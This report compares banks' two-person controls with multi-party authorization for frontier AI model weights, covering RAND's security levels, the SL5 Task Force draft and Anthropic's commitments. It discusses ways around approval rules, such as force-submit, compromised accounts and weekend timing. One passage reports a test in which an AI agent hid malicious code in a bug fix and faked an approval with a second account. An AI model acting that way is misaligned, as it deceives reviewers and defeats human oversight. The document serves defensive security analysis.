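# Multi-party authorization for access to frontier model weights, designed on banking precedents

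## Model weights and the two-person controls banks use

Multi-party authorization is a technical rule that blocks an action until a set number of authorized people have approved it. Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers now apply such a rule to the weights of their strongest models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Banks have used similar rules for much longer. In a well-run bank, no employee can open the vault or send a large payment alone. Bank examiners have described in some detail how these controls should work, so AI developers can borrow from that guidance. How much of it carries over depends on what weights are and who handles them.

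### What weights are and who handles them

A language model turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers that the model multiplies by and adds. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well, and the result is a set of files. The research organization RAND (2024) put the size of those files in the terabytes for a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time.

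Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the fixed structure into which the weights fit, to run the model. The computing power costs an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A developer that serves a model over the internet can also watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and close accounts, but it cannot do this for a stolen copy on someone else's machines.

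Controls on model weights have to stop a copy from leaving the developer, because a stolen copy can't be recalled. The owner of a stolen password can change it so that the old one stops working, but a developer can't disable stolen weights this way because they can run without contacting it. Even if police seize one disk, they might not know how many other copies exist. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked beyond recall by 2024. RAND cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

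The size of model weights helps the defender somewhat. One terabyte takes more than two hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which gives monitoring software time to notice the transfer, although a terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive. Something like a vault is also at least conceivable for weights, because they are a definite object. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a developer can isolate as a discrete digital artifact, with the research know-how behind a model, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

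Model weights are harder to lock away than the contents of a bank vault because a developer has to read them constantly. RAND considered five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, public service through an application programming interface (which customers' software uses to send requests), and installations that a separate organization runs itself. During training, a job running on thousands of chips holds the weights in memory and saves copies at intervals, so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, load the weights and keep them in memory all day. Researchers open trained models to fine-tune them (train them a little further for some purpose) or to study how they work. Infrastructure staff run the storage, networks and permissions system. They may seldom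 need the weights for their own work, but some of them could give themselves access. Where the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's employees look after the buildings and hardware.

Programs do most of the reading of model weights, and a public service would stall if each server had to wait for two people to approve before loading a model. Developers therefore have to reserve two-person approval for rarer events, such as giving a person access, sending the weights to a new location, or changing the software that may read them. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, so a developer can put narrow interfaces in front of the files and keep most people away from them. RAND also advises reducing the number of people with access, and it lists multi-party authorization among the measures for the third of its five security levels,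 where the threat includes insiders who could misuse the legitimate access their jobs give them. The same measures hamper an outsider who has stolen an employee's login.

### The vault

Dual control requires two people to act together to reach an asset or complete an action. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* (2006), a short answer written for bank staff, gives the example of a vault whose lock takes both a key and a combination. One employee has the key and another has the combination, so neither can reach the cash alone.

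Vault security also depends on the procedures around the lock. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, use its *Internal Control Questionnaires and Verification Procedures* (2007) to question banks about these procedures. They ask whether the people who open and close the vault sign a register, and whether a second officer checks the settings of the time clock. They also ask whether the bank changes the combinations periodically and whenever a custodian changes, since a departing custodian would still know the old combination. Under *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018), examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank supervisor, check that duplicate keys and combinations are also under dual control. Otherwise, an employee who knows the combination could get in alone by finding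 the spare key.

Banks apply the two-person rule to handling money as well as to unlocking it, so that the second person can watch what is done with it. The OCC expects two people to prepare currency shipments, two to receive and count them, and two to open the bags that customers leave in the night depository, record them and count their contents. An approval rule for model weights could easily leave out the second person watching, if one person approves a request and the other then works alone with whatever the approval unlocks.

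Banks require two people to access reserve cash, but not a teller's drawer. A teller has sole access to a drawer that holds cash up to a set limit, so one identifiable person answers for any shortage. In effect, the bank accepts that one dishonest teller can take the contents of one drawer. A developer has no obvious equivalent of the small drawer, because anyone who can copy the full weights once can take the whole model.

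### The wire room

A bank's wire room is a closer model for weights than its vault, because employees there move money by typing. US banks send many of their large payments through the Fedwire Funds Service, which accepts any amount up to one cent short of a billion dollars. Settlement is immediate, final and irrevocable (FDIC, *Wire Transfers*, 2025), so the important checks have to come before a payment is released.

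Banks use a procedure called maker-checker, in which one person enters a transaction and another must approve it. For a wire transfer, a clerk logs the customer's instruction, gives it a time stamp or sequence number, and checks the signature against a list of authorized signatures, which also shows how much money each person may release. An operator then keys the order into FedLine, the system through which the bank reaches Fedwire. The guidance page *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)* calls for a second staff member to verify the order for accuracy and authorization before it leaves the bank.

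The OCC questionnaire is stricter. Someone other than the clerk who received the order should review whether the transaction is proper, and a supervisor should check every transaction before release. Work should also flow in only one direction, so that an employee cannot get an order back and alter it after others have checked it.

Banks let more senior staff approve larger transactions. FDIC examiners look for dollar limits on the staff who enter or approve instructions. The OCC's *Internal Control* (2001) recommends that an appropriate level of management approve every transaction above a specified amount, with two signatures. At a hypothetical bank, a supervisor can release up to $100,000 and a department head up to $5 million, while anything larger needs two senior officers. A corrupt operator and a corrupt supervisor could together steal $100,000 at a time, but to take $10 million in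 one payment they would have to recruit or deceive two senior officers. Restrictions on the time of day, the recipient's country and new recipients further limit the opportunities for theft.

The same pair could send a hundred payments of $100,000 each. Banks guard against this with daily reconciliation, in which a third person compares the bank's own record of payments with a record from another source and investigates any difference. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), guidance from the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), assigns initiation, approval and reconciliation to different employees wherever the institution has enough staff. Under the State of Michigan's *Wire Transfers*, an employee who can send wires through a corporate credit union should not also reconcile the statement from it. The initiator and approver must not be able to alter the second record, so the FDIC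 wants reports or logs "not generated from the same systems."

Small institutions cannot always find three suitable people. In such cases, the NCUA accepts approval by a member of the board or supervisory committee. The FDIC tells examiners to look for compensating controls, such as requiring two approvals.

Reconciliation is harder to apply to weights than to payments. A fraudulent payment leaves an account short, which shows up when somebody adds up the figures, but copying a file removes nothing, so an inventory of the weights would still balance. A reconciler of weight access would have to compare, for example, the list of approved requests against an independent record of the data that left the storage system. Even then, the developer would discover the theft too late to get the weights back, though it might identify the thief and prevent a second theft.

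### Four terms that are easy to confuse

BankersOnline warns that people often confuse dual control with segregation of duties, which means giving different steps of one process to different people so that nobody can complete it alone. In BankersOnline's example, one employee may make debit entries to an account, and another, who cannot make entries, reconciles it. The two never have to be in the same room. The first can make a false entry without help, and the protection is that the second is likely to find it. At the vault, which is under dual control, neither employee can accomplish anything without the other.

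Maker-checker is a form of segregation of duties in which one person enters a transaction and another must approve it before it takes effect. If an operator keys in a wire for $40,000, the bank doesn't send the money until a colleague has compared the entry with the customer's instruction and released it. The checker has to judge whether the payment is right, whereas an employee who turns a key at the vault doesn't have to consider why it is being opened. Multi-party authorization for weights also requires checkers to judge each request, with software enforcing the approval step and the developer choosing the number of checkers.

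Split knowledge means dividing a key or secret so that no one person holds enough to use it. The vault with a key and a combination does not quite qualify, because one employee knows the whole combination. If the bank instead gives the first three digits of a six-digit combination to one officer and the last three to another, neither can open the lock directly. But each officer then has only a thousand combinations to try instead of a million, which might be few enough to try them all.

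Simple arithmetic removes this weakness. Suppose the combination is 482913. The bank picks a random six-digit number, such as 705216, and gives it to one officer. It gives the other officer 777697, chosen so that the last six digits of the sum are the combination (705216 + 777697 = 1482913). An officer who sees only one of the numbers still faces a million equally likely combinations, but the two officers together can add their numbers to recover the right one.

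For cash machines, OCC examiners also check whether staff who have custody of bank cards are barred from custody of the matching PINs, and whether encryption keys are under the dual control of people outside card issuance. A developer that encrypts its stored weights could similarly divide the decryption key. Dividing the key protects the weights only until the parts are combined. Some person or machine then has the entire key, and protecting the weights depends on other controls.

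### What the controls assume

An examiners' manual describes the controls a bank should have, but it is not evidence of how often they stop a thief. All of these controls also depend on conditions that the two-person rule cannot guarantee.

The simplest assumption behind two-person control is that the two people do not collude. If one employee in a thousand would steal given the chance, and each employee's honesty is independent of the others', both members of a randomly chosen pair will be willing about once in a million. But if the second employee reports to the first and would go along with a dishonest request half the time, the figure becomes one in two thousand, so the second signature only halves the risk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the OCC asks about matters that seem remote from payments, such as whether a bank keeps relatives of wire-room staff out of its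 bookkeeping and data-processing departments, and whether it moves employees who have given notice out of sensitive work.

Job rotation and mandatory leave add a check by someone outside the usual pair. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) calls for at least two consecutive weeks away, with a colleague doing the absent employee's daily work, because most internal frauds stay hidden only if the offender is constantly present. A theft of model weights that is finished in an afternoon doesn't require the thief's continued presence, so mandatory leave probably protects an AI developer less than it protects a bank.

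The controls also assume that the approver reviews each request. The OCC concedes that even well-trained staff with the best intentions "can become distracted, careless, tired, or confused." An approver who approves everything adds only a short delay and a name in the log. Even a careful checker is relying on the maker if they see only the maker's summary of a payment and can't compare the payment with the customer's original instruction.

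Finally, it must not be possible to bypass the procedure. A software rule can be easier to bypass than a vault door, because a changed setting or a second account may be enough. Examiners using the FDIC procedures therefore check that nobody with authority to send wires has more than one set of credentials, since such a person could act as both maker and checker. They also check that administrators, who set up and delete users, cannot make transactions. The OCC adds that overrides and any use of a terminal outside authorized hours should require a supervisor's approval.

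Bypassing two-person control is sometimes legitimate, such as when an approver is ill or a system fails. The FDIC expects a bank's continuity plans to cover both absent staff and failed systems. A model developer whose inference servers go down at night has the same need, but any emergency access it sets up will also attract thieves.

A developer that wants to put its weights behind such a rule therefore has five design questions to answer:

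- How independent must approvers be, both of the person asking and of each other?
- How many approvals should the rule require, and from how large a pool of eligible people?
- What will keep approval from becoming automatic?
- How can the rule bind the administrators who run the system that enforces it?
- How can staff get emergency access without creating an easier way in for everyone else?

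## Multi-party access in RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft standard

Bank examiners work from manuals that specify who has to approve what. The closest equivalent for model weights is a set of benchmarks in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which describes five security levels and lists the measures a developer would probably need for each. Some of those measures require two or more people to act together. In 2026 a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, published a draft standard for the highest level that includes its own two-person rule.

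### How RAND built its levels

RAND based the benchmarks largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government national security staff, six came from the information security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers. Only two specialized in insider threats, although insiders are a major reason to require a second person's approval. RAND notes that the experts sometimes disagreed significantly and not all of them supported every recommendation.

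Each level corresponds to a class of attacker. A developer at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 extends this to criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, the kind that the top cyber powers can carry out more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers most of the handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states. For SL5, RAND asks only that a developer could plausibly claim to stop such attacks, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve this level.

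RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." It wants them to inform a security team's decisions, so a developer may depart from a measure if it gets the same protection another way. The exact numbers deserve some caution because they come from expert judgment rather than data on thefts. For example, RAND limits one type of access to 100 people but elsewhere suggests a limit of 50 accounts for what appears to be the same type.

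### The requirements by level

RAND's multi-party measures begin at SL3, and a developer at SL4 or SL5 must keep all the controls from the levels below. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, but warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a developer at that level.

| Level | Event | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Copying the full weights | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each instance |
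| SL3 | Changing sensitive code | At least two people approve, with no way to bypass them |
| SL3 | Taking any sensitive action | Security staff review the action before it happens |
| SL3 | Holding access to the weights | Nobody has standing access; caps of 100, 50 and 20 people apply to three kinds of access |
| SL4 | Changing the weight-interface code | At least 24 hours pass between proposal and approval |
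| SL4 | Entering the protected area | Neither one person nor a pair can enter without further approval or validation |
| SL5 | Working with the system | Nobody works alone |
| SL5 | Taking data out of the isolated network | Several people review and approve the removal |
| SL5 | Losing a key | Nobody can recover the key or request another way in |

### SL3: copies, code and people

A developer sometimes has good reason to copy its full weights, such as when it opens a new data center or duplicates a model that serves customers. At SL3, RAND wants several people to approve each time this happens, including a "key executive stakeholder" such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies in advance, so an engineer with approval for three has to ask again to make a fourth. The copies must also stay inside the developer's access control system, which monitors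 and records the copying.

An insider who can change the software that handles the weights could steal them without requesting a copy, for example by adding a few lines that send the weights elsewhere when the model loads. RAND therefore requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code and calls it critical that nobody can get around this rule. It mentions three ways someone might do so: a "force submit" feature that pushes a change through without approval, direct file access that bypasses the usual tools, and existing vulnerabilities in the approval system.

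Sensitive actions also need a review by security staff before they take effect, which RAND admits may cause significant delay. In its SL2 benchmark, RAND defines sensitive interactions as direct access to the weights, access to code that can reach them, and access to any code or configuration file that affects the system's security. Changing the settings of the approval rule would presumably count, so an administrator would need a review before reducing the number of approvals from two to one.

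For everyday work, RAND relies on narrow interfaces to the weights instead of a second person's approval, and it gives three examples:

- Researchers use a small set of functions that the security team has checked. They can, for instance, send data through the model and get the results back, without ever reading the weights themselves.
- Researchers run whatever code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server limits how much data can come out.
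- Engineers work freely with the weights on an isolated computer or network, in a room that nobody may enter or leave with an electronic device.

RAND suggests that the output limit might be one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to take out a one-terabyte model. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs much less than the full files, because a compressed copy may work nearly as well and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. But even a tenth of the data would take more than eight years. A developer with such a limit has much less need to check each researcher's daily work, so its approvers can concentrate on copies and code changes.

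RAND's caps also allow fewer people as the access becomes more dangerous. Up to 100 people may run arbitrary code under an output limit, up to 50 may use the isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies of the weights. How much these caps reduce the risk of collusion also depends on how many approvals the developer requires. RAND does not say whether the people who approve a copy must be among the 20 who can make one.

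SL3 allows no standing access, meaning permission that lasts until someone revokes it. RAND says people should read code through a web page instead of keeping a copy on their own machines, and should have to renew their permissions periodically, but it does not specify how often. Annual renewal would fit RAND's wording, but a thief who took over an engineer's account would then have up to a year to use it. If permission lasted only for the afternoon the engineer needed it, the stolen account would usually have no access.

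### SL4: a day's delay and a third check

Requiring two approvals doesn't help much if one attacker controls both approvers' accounts. A hacker who had taken over two engineers' laptops could use one to propose a change to the code that handles the weights and the other to approve it. The developer's records would show that two people had agreed, although neither engineer knew about the change.

At SL4, RAND requires at least 24 hours between the proposal of a change to the weight-interface code and its approval. The delay gives several other people time to see the change and block it if it looks malicious. RAND mentions an attacker who uses several employees' devices to propose and approve changes overnight. The delay only helps if someone reviews the change in that time. A change that an attacker proposes early on a Saturday could take effect on Sunday, before anyone is back at work, unless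 the developer counts only working days or has reviewers on duty at weekends.

RAND also becomes stricter about physical entry. It wants guards and digital systems on every route to the protected area, so that neither one person nor a pair can get in without further approval or validation. A bank's dual-control vault, by contrast, opens for the right pair of employees. RAND's wording means that two dishonest employees can't let themselves in, though the further validation could come from a guard or an electronic check instead of a third employee.

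Other SL4 measures protect the approval rule indirectly. RAND wants hardware to prevent anyone from editing the monitoring logs, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network, which would stop an administrator who approved an improper request from deleting the record. RAND also wants the security team to have a veto, both formally and in practice, over decisions about networks, products and the work environment that may undermine security. A reviewer with that backing can refuse a request from a product team that is in a hurry.

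### SL5: supervision and isolation

At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone, even with authorization. A second trusted and authorized person must be present, much as two bank employees count cash together, to see what happens after an approval.

RAND offers developers two ways of storing weights at this level. The first is a completely isolated network. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves it, whether on a drive, a disc or paper, and this should be rare. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. Each storage device must have room for no more than a hundredth of the weights.

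Without the approvals, the monthly limit would not stop a patient thief. At 50 gigabytes a month, a one-terabyte model could be taken out in 20 months, and a copy compressed to a quarter of that size in five. The approvers therefore have to know what is in the files they let out. That may be difficult if the files are encrypted or if an insider has disguised part of the weights as experimental results, and RAND doesn't explain how they should check.

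RAND's second option leaves much less for approvers to decide. It is a new kind of hardware security module (HSM). Ordinary HSMs are tamper-resistant devices that use secret keys without revealing them. The new kind would hold the weights and run the model inside the device. It would answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but it could not output the weights, no matter how many people requested them. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches, partly because no group of individuals could access the weights except through a few predetermined interactions. In 2024 RAND knew of no implementation, and it left open whether and how such a device should be able to copy weights to another one.

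RAND also rules out recovery of lost keys at SL5. If a password or security key is lost, the data it protects are lost too, because there is no procedure for requesting access another way. Without a recovery procedure, thieves have one less tempting target, but whether the rule is wise depends on how often developers lose keys and what data they lose as a result.

### How many people should have access

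The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some told RAND that the weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's SL3 caps look like a compromise. The limit of 20 people who can make copies is close to what the stricter experts wanted, while the limits of 50 and 100 leave room for a sizable research team.

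Part of the disagreement may be about what "access" means. A researcher who can take out a gigabyte a month is much less dangerous than one who can copy the whole model, so a single headcount for both is not very informative. RAND similarly says that safer interfaces can significantly ease the trade-off between security and productivity. But the experts hotly debated output limits, which are central to one of those interfaces. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to it. If the second group is right, the case for a small headcount is stronger.

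The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they differed mostly over details. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most controversial measures at these levels were those expected to seriously harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Constant supervision and day-long delays seem likely to be among them, so the SL3 approval rules probably have stronger expert support than the stricter rules at SL4 and SL5.

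### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, hosts the SL5 Task Force, which brings together AI developers, data center operators, chip providers and national security specialists. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practices at frontier developers do not reach SL5. The group wants to give developers the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard, which notes that their contributions do not imply endorsement.

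In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues take selected controls from SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and add guidance for AI developers. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, so a rule may be missing only because they have not written it yet.

Their main multi-party rule falls under NIST control AC-3(2), dual authorization, which amounts to multi-party authorization with two approvers. NIST lets each organization choose which commands and actions need it, and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the risks of dual authorization where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

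For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on operations that involve "covered models" (those a developer has decided need SL5 protection) or the cryptographic keys that protect them. The developer decides the exact list. One developer might require two approvals to export weights to a new site but not to start a fine-tuning run, while another might require them for both.

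The draft also requires at least one of the two people who authorize any weight operation to be a custodian at SenL-5, the highest of the task force's five sensitivity levels for staff. Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modeled on the one for US government security clearances. At the top two levels, the developer also interviews the person and their references. Custodians accept intensive monitoring of their work on the most restricted systems, limits on what they do after they leave, and a new screening every 13 months.

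Under the custodian rule, a thief who has recruited two ordinary employees must still recruit or deceive a member of a more closely vetted group to get an operation on the weights approved. The rule helps less when the thief is the custodian, because the second approver may be someone junior with lighter vetting. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting has limits against sophisticated adversaries, and they cite this as a reason dual authorization is particularly important.

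Developers may enforce the rule either by split knowledge of a cryptographic key or by an approval workflow in software. A workflow can show approvers the reason for a request and record their decisions, but an administrator who controls the software might be able to switch the check off. A split key is harder for an administrator to bypass, but the key holders may contribute their parts without learning much about the operation they are permitting. A developer could use both methods together, although the draft does not require it.

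A separate control requires two authorized people to be present at all times in the draft's Red Zones, the hardened areas that contain any system with a network path to protected information. SenL-5 staff may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the developer logs everything the escorted person does.

This could work against the custodian rule. The draft places every access point to the SL5 network inside a Red Zone, including those in remote offices, so a researcher using a terminal needs either SenL-5 status or a constant escort. Developers might respond by giving many researchers SenL-5 status. Custodians would then come from a much less exclusive group, and the draft sets no limit on that group's size comparable to RAND's cap of 20 people who can make copies.

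The draft protects the innermost systems, which hold the weights, less by requiring approval than by restricting what anyone can do. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding in these "Weight Enclaves" and require developers to test and sign all code before it enters. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers must use encrypted physical media, which makes them an obvious candidate for dual authorization, though the draft's list does not specifically include them.

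The task force appears to have revised the draft since March without giving it a new number. An unofficial web copy of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) carries an update date of June 4, 2026, but is still version 0.1. The main relevant change is to vetting. In the same copy, the task force's *Personnel Screening* describes two routes. A developer can partner with a government that investigates and clears the developer's staff, or it can apply the SenL system itself. The task force says the government route offers the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. Its *Security Architecture Overview*, also from that copy, retains both dual authorization and the two-person rule for Red Zones. A further version seems likely, since MATS's listing for its research mentoring program, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, includes the next iteration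 of the standard in the group's planned work.

### What the two documents leave open

Neither document specifies whether the requester counts toward the quorum, the number of approvals required. RAND's requirement that at least two people approve a code change could mean the author and one reviewer, or two reviewers besides the author. A dishonest engineer would need approval from one colleague under the first reading and two under the second. The draft standard is similarly ambiguous, since a custodian who wants to export the weights might count as one of the two people who authorize the export.

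The two documents also leave most of the other numbers unspecified. RAND sets a minimum of two people for code changes, but for copying the weights and for removing data from an isolated network it says only "multiple people." Thiergart and colleagues always require two, from a small test to the export of an entire model. Banks, by comparison, often require more senior approval for larger payments, and RAND similarly involves an executive when someone wants to copy the full weights. Neither document says how large the approver pool, meaning everyone eligible to approve, should be.

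The documents barely address the quality of review. RAND calls for giving reviewers time at SL4, and it wants security staff to look at sensitive actions, but it does not specify what evidence they should see or how many requests one person can reasonably check in a day. A developer could satisfy the wording with approvers who click "approve" within seconds of each request. At SL3, RAND calls for outside testers who receive employee credentials and act as malicious insiders. These testers could submit improper requests to find out whether anyone refuses them, although RAND doesn't suggest this test.

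Neither document prevents an approver from working for the person who makes the request, although RAND's separate review by security staff also provides some independence from the research team that wants access. To take RAND's own example, suppose the chief information security officer asks for a copy of the weights and approves the request as the senior executive. A deputy gives the second approval, and a member of the security team carries out the review. The developer has followed RAND's wording at every step, but the deputy and the reviewer both work for the officer who made the request.

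## What AI developers have committed to in public

RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend practices for developers. The main public evidence of developers' actual practices is their own publications. Anthropic has described its approval rule for weights and the thieves it expects its security to stop, who do not include employees allowed to request the weights.

### Anthropic's two-party control

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was such a model, but it could not rule this out. In the announcement, it listed two-party authorization for weight access among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.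 It presented the rule as an established practice taken from other security-conscious organizations.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how employees get access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a justification, and gets authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. A hacker who has stolen an employee's password would therefore also need the employee's key and a colleague's authorization.

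Anthropic's policy updates page still displays the company's non-binding plans from October 2024, which included using multi-party authorization and mandatory code review to "remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights" (Anthropic, 2026). That goal matches RAND's SL3 benchmark, which allows no standing access.

The two-party rule covers employees who want access to the weights, while Anthropic relies on code review for changes to the software around them. It requires additional reviews on "some changes," makes programmers sign their changes cryptographically, and assigns critical code to designated teams. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, which is stricter, at least on paper, two people must approve any update to sensitive code. A thief might therefore have a better chance of success by disguising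 a malicious change as a routine one than by requesting the weights openly.

Anthropic's description doesn't specify whether the second person can be on the requester's own team, how long a permission lasts, or what the approver sees besides the justification. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work, so some of its controls evidently had exceptions in May 2025, but it did not identify them.

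Anthropic says that the second approval makes it less likely that an attacker who compromises one account will reach the weights. An attacker with two accounts is harder to stop. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an example from the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests. An AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to fake an approval. This is easier on an open-source site, where anyone can register several accounts, than at a company that issues a physical key to each employee, where an attacker would have to compromise two real people's accounts.

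### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Anthropic's promises about weight theft come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In version 2.2, which was in force when Anthropic activated ASL-3, the company promised that ASL-3 models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." These attackers included criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but a footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders and state-compromised insiders.

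Anthropic distinguished basic from sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, not by their skill. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access, while a sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. A skilled programmer in the finance department who cannot request access is therefore a basic insider. A researcher who can request an afternoon's access is a sophisticated one, even if the researcher knows nothing about hacking.

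Anthropic has therefore not promised to stop anyone who is eligible to use the two-party procedure. The second approval might still stop a dishonest researcher, and Anthropic may well want it to, but the company does not claim that its ASL-3 security is good enough for that. Banks, by contrast, use maker-checker rules largely because a clerk authorized to enter payments might steal.

The exclusion used to be narrower. According to Anthropic, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025. The company called the revision minor, but it relaxed the standard in the same month as the ASL-3 announcement, when Anthropic began to apply that standard. The effect depends on how many employees can request access. Anthropic could closely watch each of about 20 people, RAND's cap on how many may copy weights, but if most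 researchers can request access, the exclusion covers a large part of the staff.

Anthropic has given different reasons for its exclusions. In version 2.2, it excluded state programs that specifically target the company because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reasoning doesn't work well for a dishonest employee, who could sell a copy to a group that the model would help. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders and state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved."

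### The dispute over cloud partners

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services. Critics on an online forum argued that Anthropic was not meeting its own security commitment, because senior people at these companies could get the weights from machines their companies control. If those people count as having authorized access, they are sophisticated insiders and fall outside the commitment. But Anthropic would then be treating the leaders of rival AI developers as authorized to access its weights. One critic inferred that Anthropic would not consider it a security incident if such an executive downloaded Claude to a personal computer.

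An Anthropic employee replied that the company seemed to meet the standard for the groups in scope, including partner staff who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. The employee said Anthropic could still treat a theft by someone out of scope as a security incident. The employee described this as a personal impression, said the decision belonged to others, and acknowledged not knowing all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

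The reply answers the critic's inference about security incidents, since a company can investigate a theft that it never promised to prevent. But it doesn't settle who counts as authorized. A cloud administrator may have no permission to read the weights but be able to grant it to themselves, and Anthropic's definitions don't make clear whether such a person is authorized.

Anthropic's approval rule also cannot bind people who reach the weights through another company's systems. Anthropic says its partners must have equivalent controls, including insider protections, multi-person code review, and approval controls for deploying models. How well the weights are protected at each partner therefore depends on how well that partner applies its own controls, and the public has even less information about this than about how Anthropic applies its rule.

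### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

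Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. The policy summarizes the security measures among them as "a number of noteworthy security controls." Anthropic may change the specific measures as long as they stay at least as robust, so it could drop two-party approval if it judged a replacement equally strong. In February, Anthropic explained that it had found the earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid."

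This flexibility would be useful if, for example, Anthropic managed to build the hardware module that RAND proposed. But Anthropic judges for itself whether a replacement is equally strong. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." That description goes slightly too far for the approval rule, because Anthropic undertakes either to keep its practice in line with the protections described in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy changes. It would break its policy if it stopped requiring a second approval without reporting the change.

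Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, are now the best public record of its two-party approval rule. In the February edition, Anthropic wrote that a second employee must approve requests for "model weights and other sensitive resources," and it withheld part of the description for public safety. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* again lists two-party approval among ten controls and again excludes sophisticated insiders. It also redacts caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since knowing which requests escape a second check could help a thief, but outsiders need the same information to judge how much the rule protects.

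Anthropic recommends considerably more for the industry than it promises to do itself. For models that could do the work of whole teams of top researchers, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It also recommends that they be able to show that even malicious insiders with the greatest access could not use the models to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require restrictions on everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unilaterally.

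Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals instead of firm commitments, may narrow the gap. As of October 19, 2026, the company aimed to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It also aimed to move toward central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behavior by people and other AI systems. These records could show what an employee does with the weights after getting permission.

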